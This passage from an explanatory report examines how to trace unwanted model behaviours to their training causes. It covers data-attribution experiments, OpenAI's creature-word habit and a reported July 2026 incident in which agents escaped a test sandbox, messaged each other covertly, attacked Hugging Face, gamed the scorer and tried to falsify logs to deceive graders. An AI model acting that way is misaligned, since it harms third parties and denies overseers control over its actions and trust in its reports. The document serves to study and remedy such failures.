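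These results cover one harmful behaviour in one model family. Xiao and Aranguri did not test whether the method works for supervised fine-tuning or for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### When no small group of examples is responsible

A ranking of training examples can fail because the cause is spread across the whole dataset. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. Yet the preference data contained no clear examples of this behaviour, and removing up to 60,000 pairs with the probe method had little effect.

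Blank and colleagues traced the behaviour to which models had written the accepted and rejected answers. In about half of the data, a large model had written every accepted answer and a small model every rejected one. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the small model's answers were accepted, the rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts and answers were the same both times, so the difference came from which answers were accepted. An investigator should therefore compare whole data sources as well as individual examples, especially if removing the top-ranked examples has little effect.

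Highly ranked material can also fail to produce the behaviour when a model trains on it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origins of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broader misconduct. They identified internal features that influenced it, searched a million web documents for text associated with those features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial instructions and responses based on the same content did. The form of the text apparently mattered as well as its subject.

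### Leave-out retraining

The direct test is to retrain the model from the same starting weights, with the same settings but without the suspected examples, and measure the behaviour. A control run removes an equal number of randomly chosen examples, because a smaller dataset can change behaviour by itself. If removing the suspected examples lowers the rate of the behaviour much more than removing random ones, the suspected examples contributed to it.

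As in other retraining comparisons, the investigator needs to train with several seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed between training runs and found that the variance between runs was roughly twice the variance from sampling test questions.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how this noise affects the evaluation of tracing methods. The standard evaluation retrains a model on many random subsets of the data and correlates the method's predictions with the results. Let λ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance that the choice of subset causes. If the evaluator averages R seeds for each subset, the correlation comes out as

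ρ / √(1 + λ/R),

where ρ is the correlation that the evaluator would find without training noise. For an image classifier, λ was 3.43. Even a perfect tracing method would then seem to have a correlation of only 0.48 with one seed per subset, and 0.77 with five. For two language-model tasks λ was much lower, at 0.19 and 0.39. Vary and his co-authors estimated the noise from two seeds per subset and corrected for it, which reproduced the usual five-seed evaluation with two to five times fewer retraining runs.

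Reinforcement learning makes leave-out tests harder to interpret because the model generates its own training examples. If an investigator removes early rollouts in which the assistant overstepped, the assistant's later rollouts will differ, and it may relearn the same behaviour. Tracing methods also have a shorter history in this setting. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) calls reinforcement learning after pre-training a critical gap in attribution research, and uses attribution scores to filter out rollouts with faulty reasoning.

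### BehaviorTrace: a behaviour with a known cause

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested tracing methods on a behaviour whose cause was known, and introduced BehaviorTrace, an open set of tools for such tests. Nautiyal taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". The model first trained on ten examples of this response, then went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which it wrote four answers, or rollouts, to each prompt. During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT". A good tracing method should pick out the rollouts that received this bonus.

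Nautiyal first ranked whole training steps and counted how many of the top-ranked rollouts had received the bonus. The targeted methods compared each step's gradient with the gradient for producing the planted word. As a control that ignored the behaviour, Nautiyal ranked steps by gradient size alone.

| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behaviour's gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
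| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

All the targeted methods were more than four times as accurate as chance, but the control, gradient size alone, did at least as well as the best of them on two of the three seeds. This is because the training procedure compares the four answers to a prompt with one another, and produces no update if all four earn the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps with bonuses had larger gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned something, but not the rollouts that taught it the planted word. Among the early steps that did change the weights, every method was within about 0.03 of chance. That was partly unavoidable, because all the rollouts in a step shared one recorded gradient.

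Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each rollout. By the checkpoint used for this test, 82–93% of answers contained the planted word, so an answer without it was unusual for the model. The probability the model assigned to each answer identified the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method. After Nautiyal corrected for this probability, similarity to the behaviour's gradient was no better than chance on seed 0 but better on seeds 1 and 2. Gradient size identified the behaviour on seeds 0 and 2 but not on seed 1. When Nautiyal generated new answers from the seed 1 model, the similarity score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, where 0.5 is chance, so the method appeared to work on one sample of the model's answers but not on the other.

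On all three seeds, the gradient for the planted word alone, taken from inside real answers, pointed in a similar direction to the target. It did not when Nautiyal built the target from an artificial reply that began with the word. Tracing particular words or passages may therefore work better than tracing whole rollouts, though it would be harder for a behaviour such as flattery, which can run through an entire answer.

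### Removing the rewarded rollouts

Leave-out retraining gave clearer evidence than the gradient methods. In a closely matched earlier setup, Nautiyal removed the rollouts that had earned the bonus and retrained with each of the three seeds. The share of test prompts that produced the planted word fell by 0.350, 0.150 and 0.300. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other rollouts changed it by 0.000 every time. The rewarded rollouts therefore strengthened the behaviour, even though the gradient methods could not reliably identify them in the main experiment.

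In the earlier setup, the bonus was available throughout training, whereas in the later one it was available only in the first 200 steps. The earlier runs also came before Nautiyal introduced checks that each run had started afresh and contained the full number of rollouts. Those checks later caught a run that had silently resumed from an old checkpoint and mixed two training histories. On seed 0, the planted word still appeared for about 65% of the prompts after the removal because the ten initial examples had already taught the association, so the fall of 0.350 measures only what reinforcement learning added.

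The main experiment also showed how much the behaviour can vary without any change in settings. On the final checkpoints, the three seeds produced the planted word for 1.000, 0.400 and 0.700 of the 20 test prompts. These values have a standard deviation of 0.3. If an investigator compared three ordinary runs with three separate runs that lacked the suspected rollouts, and both groups varied this much, the standard error of the difference would be

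0.3 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.24.

The average fall in the leave-out test was 0.27, so this kind of comparison could easily miss a real effect of that size. Matching the runs by seed helps if the seed accounts for much of the variation. The steady result for random removal suggests that it did in the earlier setup.

Nautiyal acknowledges that the findings come from three seeds, one small model, one training algorithm and one planted word. A text search for "QZXBT" would have found nearly all the relevant rollouts, whereas tracing would be most useful for behaviours that have no such marker. The logs stored only hashes, short codes computed from the text, so the tests on individual rollouts used newly generated answers instead of the originals. Those tests also used only one checkpoint step and one of the targeted methods.

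### What the version record has to add

Even a perfect trace would not show whether a widening came from the specification or the optimiser. Suppose an investigator traces the coding assistant's overstepping to 300 rollouts of one exercise, "prepare this project for release", in which the assistant rewrote the deployment settings and scored well. Retraining without them reduces overstepping from 20% to 8%. If the developer added the exercise in April, this would be specification-side expansion. But if the exercise had been in training since January, with the same grader and the same share of the mix, and the assistant tried the rewrites only after longer training, it would be pursuit-side expansion that exposed a pre-existing reward flaw.

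The tracing methods could give identical results in both cases, because they work from the rollouts, rewards and updates, which don't include the exercise's history. The investigator has to look up when the exercise entered training, how often training used it, and whether its grader or software had changed. Scoring the same rollouts with the January grader would then show whether that grader already favoured the rewrites.

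This is possible only if the developer stores the full text of each rollout with its exercise, grader version, reward and training step.

The record can also partly support both explanations. If the exercise was new in April but the assistant began to rewrite settings only late in a longer run, the widening may have required both the new exercise and the longer run. The investigator would have to retrain with each change alone to find out.

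## Two investigations examined: OpenAI's creature words and its July 2026 agent incident

Investigators of real cases rarely have complete records or the resources for all the retraining runs they would like. In 2026 OpenAI published explanations of two unwanted changes in its models. One was a habit of mentioning goblins, and the other ended with its agents attacking another company. OpenAI found plausible causes for both but published no training run that isolates any of them.

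### From a rise in traffic to one personality

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. A rise that large is unlikely to be ordinary fluctuation, but the researcher chose the word because it already seemed common, which made an increase easier to find. The count also came from live traffic, so the rise could have come from users asking more about fantasy games. OpenAI could have tested this by also counting words such as "dragon" and "wizard".

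The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where the word was concentrated. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Nerdy responses therefore had

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many mentions per response as the rest of the traffic. A general fashion for goblins on the internet would have spread more evenly, so it cannot explain most of the rise. But the concentration could still have come from the instructions, the users or the training. The Nerdy instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which might produce goblins without any special training. People who chose the personality might also have talked more about fantasy.

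OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Its users remained, which helps to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the users' interests. OpenAI attributes a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking's creature words to this change. Total goblin mentions would have fallen by about 66% if former Nerdy users then saw them at the ordinary rate, but would hardly have fallen if the users' interests had been responsible. The drop suggests that the instructions mattered, but doesn't explain why they affected this model so strongly.

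### What the Nerdy reward favoured

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score the creature-word answers higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Higher scores on tasks about fantasy cannot explain this result, since Codex compared answers to the same task.

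OpenAI gave neither the number of datasets nor the size of the advantage. The percentage could mean 16 of 21 datasets or 32 of 42, for example. If there were 21 independent datasets, a reward with no preference would favour creature words in 16 or more of them about 1.3% of the time. But OpenAI picked this reward from among others, and with ten such rewards, the chance that at least one would reach 16 is about one in eight. With 42 datasets, chance would be a much poorer explanation. OpenAI also suspected the personality training before the audit, which makes a coincidence less likely.

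The audit does not show that the reward responded to the words themselves. Answers that mention goblins may also contain more jokes, and the reward may have favoured the jokes. OpenAI could test this by replacing "a little goblin in your code" with "a little bug in your code" and scoring the answer again. Training would reinforce the word "goblin" in either case, because training makes the whole rewarded answer more likely.

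When OpenAI introduced the reward matters more for attribution, but OpenAI did not publish the date. If GPT-5.1 was the first model trained with this reward, the habit began as specification-side expansion. If earlier models were also trained with it, the reward already had a flaw that became visible only later. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, so the second explanation remains possible.

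### Spread beyond the Nerdy instructions

Although the reward applied only with the Nerdy instructions, OpenAI found that creature words rose by nearly the same relative proportion without them. The habit was therefore not confined to those instructions, but similar relative rises can occur even when the frequencies are very different. Suppose the 78-fold gap held throughout training and Nerdy mentions rose from 2% of answers to 8%. Mentions in other answers would then have risen from about 0.03% to 0.10%. Both rates would have quadrupled, but the difference between them would have grown from about 2 percentage points to nearly 8. The habit spread completely in relative terms, though in percentage points it remained mostly limited to answers given with the Nerdy instructions.

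OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. The main alternative is that some other reward, active in both conditions, also favoured creature words. The audit makes this less likely, but even a weak preference could matter if the reward applied to every answer. Only a training run without the Nerdy reward could rule out this alternative.

Outside researchers have shown that training under one prompt can be enough to spread such a habit. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers that always included the word "Goblin". They fine-tuned copies of two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on these answers, each copy under one of 15 system prompts, and tested every copy under all 15. Copies trained under "You are a helpful assistant" used the word widely across the prompts, while copies trained under some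 other prompts used it mostly under the prompt they were trained with.

To explain the difference, Zhao and colleagues propose that a model's default persona, the character it adopts without special instructions, influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default would then change something that all prompts share. Before training, they measured how close each prompt was to the default by averaging the model's internal activations over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and comparing the averages. They repeated the experiment with flattery, reward hacking and short reasoning, bringing the total to 120 fine-tuned models. The farther the training prompt was from the default, the more the learned behaviour was confined to it. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

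They also tested the explanation by teaching a model, before the goblin training, to answer under a playful prompt as it would by default. The goblin rate under the playful prompt then exceeded the average under other prompts by 51.3 percentage points, down from 61.9 without this step. When the preliminary training matched two unrelated personas instead, the gap was 62.4 points. The effect on goblins was therefore modest but in the predicted direction.

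These models learned from examples that all contained the word, whereas OpenAI's learned from a reward that only tended to favour it. Zhao and colleagues' findings therefore support the possibility of transfer but don't show how much of the rise in OpenAI's models it explains. OpenAI could calculate how close the Nerdy instructions were to ChatGPT's default persona, which would at least show whether to expect wide transfer.

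### Reused answers and the rise in GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but its use of creature words increased again over GPT-5.4's. The habit could therefore appear in the product without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI points to the feedback loop in which rewarded answers containing creature words became examples for later fine-tuning.

Besides the "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, OpenAI identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as part of the same habit. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A simple word count would have wrongly included "frog" in the habit, so investigators need to read a sample of the uses they count.

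Reuse alone need not make a habit more common. A model that trains on a random sample of its own answers should keep roughly the same rate. The rate rises if the developer selects the answers with a grader that favours the habit. Suppose a fraction p of answers mention goblins, and the grader is twice as likely to keep those answers as others. The fraction among the kept answers is

2p / (1 + p).

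This raises a 2% rate to 3.9% after one round, 7.5% after two and 14% after three, if each new model reproduces the rate in its examples. Reuse can also move a habit between settings. If a tenth of an ordinary dataset is old Nerdy answers with the instructions removed, and 8% of those mention goblins, they add 0.8 percentage points to the dataset's rate at once. OpenAI did not report whether either happened, or how many of the examples came from earlier models.

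OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5 started training before the company had found the cause. The Nerdy reward may therefore have been active during that training, even though the product never offered the personality. The new rise could have come from the reward, the reused answers or both.

OpenAI would need four versions of the run to separate the effect of the reward from that of the creature-word examples: one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone. It published none of them, and it later removed the reward and filtered the examples at the same time, so a fall in creature words in the next model would not show how much each change contributed.

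There is good evidence that the reward favoured the habit, and reasonable evidence that the habit then generalised. Reused answers may plausibly have played a role, but this is untested. Between a model that predates the reward and GPT-5.4, the habit's spread outside Nerdy probably needed both the new reward and the model's tendency to generalise, which makes it an interaction. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, any effect of newly added examples would be specification-side expansion, even though an earlier model wrote them.

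### An incident without a clear baseline

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages during the test, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked on the investigation.

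Neither organisation reported how often earlier models had done anything similar on this test, so readers cannot calculate how much the rate changed. Outsiders also cannot calculate which of the two models involved was more likely to join the attack without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched with each. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI may have launched far more agents with the research model.

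OpenAI's explanation instead rests on several narrower pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | What it compares | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds actions earned reward in training | Nothing; these are single examples | A flaw in the specification, of unknown age |
| Such actions became more common | Earlier and later parts of a training run | Pursuit-side only if the environments stayed the same |
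| Agents used unofficial channels to communicate | Earlier and later parts of a training run | An interaction, if training with a collaboration tool generalised |
| No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 test tasks | Unsolved tasks and the rest | An interaction between the tasks and the agents' persistence |
| Participation varied with reasoning effort | Smaller and larger limits on reasoning | Pursuit-side |
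| Attacks fell more than a hundredfold in a later test | Research and production harnesses | Mainly specification-side, through instructions |

### Rewarded actions and changing environments

OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It was allowed to send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs. Instead, it found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a positive reward. In another task, the agent had to publish a post with a particular date, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying system, changed the date and again earned a reward.

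These examples show that at least some rewards depended only on the result, not on how the agent achieved it. Training would therefore reinforce going out of bounds whenever an agent succeeded that way. The examples do not show how often this happened or whether earlier models had trained on the same tasks, so the flaw could be new or old.

OpenAI had AI systems review the agents' written reasoning and found that out-of-bounds probing increased over part of one training run that contributed to the research model. The behaviour is therefore unlikely to have first appeared in the July test. But the measure depends on what the model writes, so a model that became more explicit about its plans would also seem to probe more.

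The rise would be pursuit-side expansion if the environments had stayed the same. OpenAI does not state that they did, and parts of its account suggest they changed. The company tries to repair faulty tasks during training. It also reports that unstable infrastructure and configuration errors made some tasks impossible to solve as intended, and that agents probed most when the expected tools or internet access failed. If these failures became more common during the run, probing could have increased without a change in the model's disposition.

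The agents also changed the environment themselves. From April onwards they left files on a service that many training runs shared, and in May other agents began to find messages there and add their own. OpenAI trained the research model while this unofficial message board existed. An agent in late May could read messages that had not existed in early April, although no designer had added them. This resembles the feedback loop behind the creature words, since one agent's output became part of the specification for the next, but the output returned through the training environment rather than through fine-tuning data.

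OpenAI could separate the two causes by running early and late checkpoints in the same restored environment, once with an empty message board and once with a full one. It moved the model's checkpoints to restricted storage after the incident, so in principle it could still run this test.

### Communication between agents

OpenAI trains its frontier models to divide work among several agents, which exchange information through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents in training also improvised other channels when that tool was not available. An agent might leave a note for itself, and another would find it and infer that other agents were present. OpenAI believes that this behaviour began as generalisation from the collaboration tool and that training then reinforced it.

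That explanation is credible, but a simpler one is also possible. If an agent earns a reward after finding a useful answer in another agent's note, training will strengthen the habit of looking for notes, even in a model that has never used the official tool. The measurements fit the simpler explanation at least as well. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during training, while more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A growing general inclination to collaborate should have raised the overall rate too. OpenAI could compare the explanations by training one branch without the collaboration tool and another with the tool but no way to leave notes.

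METR found that agents in the July test often helped other agents to their own disadvantage. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt at the task but give the other agents useful information. This suggests that the agents were disposed to cooperate even when it didn't help their own scores. One researcher pointed out to METR that training to collaborate could explain why agents followed requests from other agents, but this was outside the scope of the investigation.

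### Unsolved tasks and long runs

Across many attempts, no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. According to OpenAI's figures, an unsolved task was therefore about

(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as any other. Task difficulty was clearly involved, but agents with solvable tasks also finished sooner and had less time to find the board.

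A task that no model has solved may still be possible, but METR cites an estimate from ExploitGym that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified weakness. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well over the 198 that no model has solved. The estimate may be too high, or models may have solved some of these tasks by other means, since OpenAI's scorer did not check the method.

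Impossible tasks are part of the specification, but they do not cause an attack by themselves. An agent that gives up after ten failures will leave them unsolved and do no harm. OpenAI trained the research model to be highly persistent, and it rarely gave up. If the incident required both impossible tasks and persistence, neither fully explains it. To measure how the two interact, OpenAI would need to run persistent and less persistent models on solvable and unsolvable tasks.

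Run-time effort gives the clearest evidence of a pursuit-side cause. OpenAI allowed its agents different amounts of reasoning and found that agents that used more could be more likely to join the message board. Some of this increase would occur even if longer reasoning did not change an agent's inclinations. If agents had a constant 1% chance of finding and joining the board each hour, about 10% would join within ten hours and 40% within fifty. This still counts as a pursuit-side cause, because the longer limit gives the same model more time to search.

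But the agents were not independent, which makes participation rates hard to interpret. METR found that participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% after one agent confirmed a way in. If the outcomes of 1,200 agents have a correlation of only 0.1, they provide about as much information as ten independent agents. OpenAI would need to repeat the whole test with separate groups to learn how often such an attack develops.

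### What the agents were trying to achieve

The two reports differ on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Early in the test, agents had discovered how to calculate the correct hidden strings and could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer.

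METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scorer or obtain its code, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not check these classifications in detail and warns that the two motives often overlapped.

If METR is right, the mismatch between the stated rule and the actual scorer contributed to the incident. According to the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other method, but OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents were trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. If the instructions had described the scorer accurately, the agents might have submitted their answers early, which would still have been cheating, but on a much smaller scale.

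Misunderstood instructions are a less likely explanation. METR looked for agents that had decided attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, and found none in the transcripts it checked. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the shutdown experiments, by contrast, clearer instructions removed most of the resistance in several models.

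### The follow-up test with production instructions

After the incident, OpenAI created a test to measure how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI reports a preliminary result that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt from its products. The production prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, while research models normally receive a short, generic prompt. OpenAI calls the harness ChatGPT's in one place in its report and Codex's in another.

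A fall of that size suggests that instructions and tools strongly affect the behaviour. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result does not show which change caused it. The production prompt may also have suppressed a disposition that came from training, so the prompt's absence did not necessarily cause the incident.

It is also unclear which model OpenAI tested. The company had stopped running the research model by 25 July, so the result may come from GPT-5.6 Sol or another model. OpenAI did not publish the number of runs. If the original rate was 20%, a hundredfold fall would bring it to 0.2%, and OpenAI would need about 1,500 runs without an attack to put the 95% upper confidence limit that low.

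### What METR and Redwood Research could not establish

The outside investigators could say little about training because their agreement with OpenAI excluded it. METR states that it did not cover how the behaviour arose during training. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI also removed some context about the research model's training and use from the published text. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers, so they could not repeat a task with a different prompt, time limit or checkpoint.

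They did have unusually good access to the incident itself. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, they examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. To check whether the collection was complete, they chose 100 messages at random and found the exact action behind 93 of them. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

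But OpenAI had selected those transcripts by searching for agents that used the message board. The investigators could therefore describe how these agents behaved, but could not compare them with agents that had the same tasks and never used the board. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, because the transcripts were too long for people to read in full. METR found it making errors and describing agents' conduct too charitably. The model had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately deceptive.

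### Access, controls and independence

| | Creature words | July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Access | OpenAI had its traffic, rewards, training samples and fine-tuning data | OpenAI had its training records; METR and Redwood Research had transcripts and messages from the test |
| Controls | Answers to the same tasks; training samples with and without the Nerdy instructions | Different reasoning limits; research and production harnesses |
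| Missing comparison | Training without the Nerdy reward or the reused answers | Training with fixed environments or without the collaboration tool |
| Independence | No outside investigation of OpenAI's data; a separate laboratory test of transfer | An outside investigation of the agents' conduct, but not of its origin in training |

OpenAI had better controls for the creature words, even though the agent incident was far more serious and received more outside scrutiny. The words were easy to count, and the company could compare answers to the same task. Out-of-bounds behaviour was harder to recognise because OpenAI had to infer it from long records of reasoning and action.

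The outside investigation makes the description of the incident more credible, but not OpenAI's account of training. METR did not see the company's report before publication and had not agreed to verify the report's claims. It accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's text. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its wish to keep companies willing to invite investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

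Outsiders can run at least one experiment on the creature words. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that before OpenAI explained where the habit came from, users had noticed an instruction in Codex telling GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins and other creatures. OpenAI then published a command that removes the instruction. Anyone with access to that version of Codex could give GPT-5.5 the same tasks with and without the instruction and measure how much it suppressed the habit, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with the research model.

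## How the attribution determines the remedy

A remedy for one cause of a widening may do nothing about another. If the coding assistant oversteps because its developer trained it for longer, restoring the March instructions will not help. If the April reward is the cause, a shorter training run will reduce the overstepping, but it will return when the developer next trains for longer.

| Cause of the widening | Remedy | Why it works |
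|---|---|---|
| A new or reweighted reward | Restore the old reward or reduce the new signal's weight, then retrain | Training no longer favours the wide behaviour |
| A grader or environment that was always flawed | Repair it, then retrain | An older version would contain the same flaw |
| More optimisation pressure on a flawed reward | Limit the pressure for now, have people rate the new outputs, and repair the reward | Ratings reveal where the reward fails on outputs that earlier models never produced |
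| Spread beyond the rewarded condition | Train on contrasting situations | The behaviour now loses reward where the developer does not want it |
| Long effort at run time | Limit time and attempts, and reward safe stopping | The model has fewer chances to go out of bounds and less reason to |
| New instructions or tools | Edit the instructions or withdraw the tool | The change takes effect at once, without training |

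Restoring the old reward does not change the weights that the new reward has already shaped, so the developer must also retrain. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the change is safer than continuing from the April weights, because a learned habit can persist through corrective training. For example, the models that Mishra and colleagues had taught to choose option A recovered unevenly.

Adding contrasting exercises helps when the developer wants to keep a behaviour in one setting and remove it from others. Suppose the developer rewards sweeping changes only in exercises labelled "project", and the assistant starts making them everywhere. If every exercise carries the label, an assistant that always makes sweeping changes gets as much reward as one that makes them only in projects. The developer can add the same exercises without the label and reward narrow repairs in those. An assistant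 that always makes sweeping changes then gets less reward, while sweeping changes in projects are still rewarded. A small number of such exercises may be enough, since placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent.

### Repairing something other than the cause

The cause of a change is not always the best thing to fix. Suppose the assistant's reward has slightly favoured sweeping repairs since January, and a longer training run in April makes them common. The longer run caused the widening, so a shorter run would reverse it. But the developer would lose whatever else the assistant learned from the extra training, and the overstepping would return with the next long run.

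The earlier formula for penalised training, e^(G/β), shows how much better it is to repair the reward. If the model again starts by producing the wide output 2% of the time, the rates after training are:

| | Less pressure (β = 0.02) | More pressure (β = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward (G = +0.04) | 13% | 53% |
| Repaired reward (G = −0.04) | 0.3% | 0.04% |

Reducing the pressure lowers the rate of the behaviour from 53% to 13%, which is still well above where it started. Repairing the reward lowers the rate to 0.04%, and more pressure then makes the behaviour rarer.

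Conversely, the cause can be in the specification while the better repair is elsewhere. If the developer adds harder exercises and the assistant responds by trying increasingly drastic changes, removing the exercises would stop the widening. But the developer may need the exercises to teach difficult work, and would do better to keep them and train the assistant to stop when it has no legitimate way forward.

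### The measures against creature words

OpenAI's response to the creature words shows how an incomplete diagnosis can leave a problem in place. If the company had stopped after retiring the Nerdy personality, it could reasonably have thought the problem solved until the words increased again in GPT-5.5.

OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data. Removing the reward alone might not have been enough, because a model can still learn the habit from old examples. Filtering could also delete legitimate examples, such as stories about goblins, and OpenAI did not explain how it handled these.

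OpenAI diagnosed the cause too late to correct the habit in GPT-5.5's training, so it added the Codex instruction against mentioning goblins. This was an easy patch for a harmless habit, but it left the weights unchanged and applied only in Codex. If the habit had been dangerous, the same delay could have forced OpenAI to choose between retraining a nearly finished model and relying on an instruction to restrain it.

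### Rewarding a safe stop

After the July 2026 agent incident, OpenAI acted on several suspected causes at once. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes wider use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

A calculation shows why the two parts of this remedy belong together. Suppose an agent faces an impossible task but has a 5% chance of stealing the answer if it keeps trying. A grader that checks only the answer gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then 0.05 for continuing and 0 for stopping, so training favours agents that always continue.

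The developer could give a reward of 0.1 for stopping, but the agent would then also do better abandoning any honest task with less than a 10% chance of success. If the grader instead gives no reward for stolen answers, the agent gains nothing by continuing with the impossible task, so a reward of 0.01 for stopping is enough. The agent still gains by attempting an honest task with a 2% chance of success. Checking how the agent got its answer therefore lets the developer teach safe stopping without losing much useful persistence.

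This works only if the grader notices the theft. If it misses half the thefts, continuing is worth 0.025, and a stopping reward of 0.01 is too small. Agents may also try to hide what they did. OpenAI found that the models in the incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to deceive the automated grader. However, none of the attempts it observed to falsify their record of tool use changed the logs that graders see.

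OpenAI is also building training environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, because some agents in the incident had adopted goals from messages that other agents left. Others teach agents to stay within their permissions after they find new tools or exposed passwords. The company is adding pre-training examples about unauthorised access and harm to third parties, and strengthening its filters for model-written data that could teach misconduct.

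OpenAI reports that, in its own evaluations, the later GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This is weak evidence for any particular remedy because the two models differ in many ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the model's awareness of tests.

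### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A remedy that changes the reward changes the specification again, and it can widen a different behaviour. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies attempts to correct a single bias, such as a reward model's preference for long answers. Reward bias substitution occurs when the correction leads the model to exploit a different bias.

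Suppose a model can give three kinds of answer, and its developer subtracts 0.3 from the reward for long ones:

| Answer | Original reward | Reward with the length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Short and careful | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Short and overconfident | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The developer wants short, careful answers, but training now favours short, overconfident ones. Among short answers, the reward had always scored overconfident ones higher than careful ones. That flaw had no effect until the length penalty was added, because long, careful answers had scored highest.

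Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using four seeds for each penalty strength. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was correct. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the damage.

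Training without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged the model from expressing doubt, and that the reward model scored the more confident answers higher. Shorter answers might also have left out reasoning that helped the model reach the right answer. Training with the length penalty but no reward model would help to separate these explanations.

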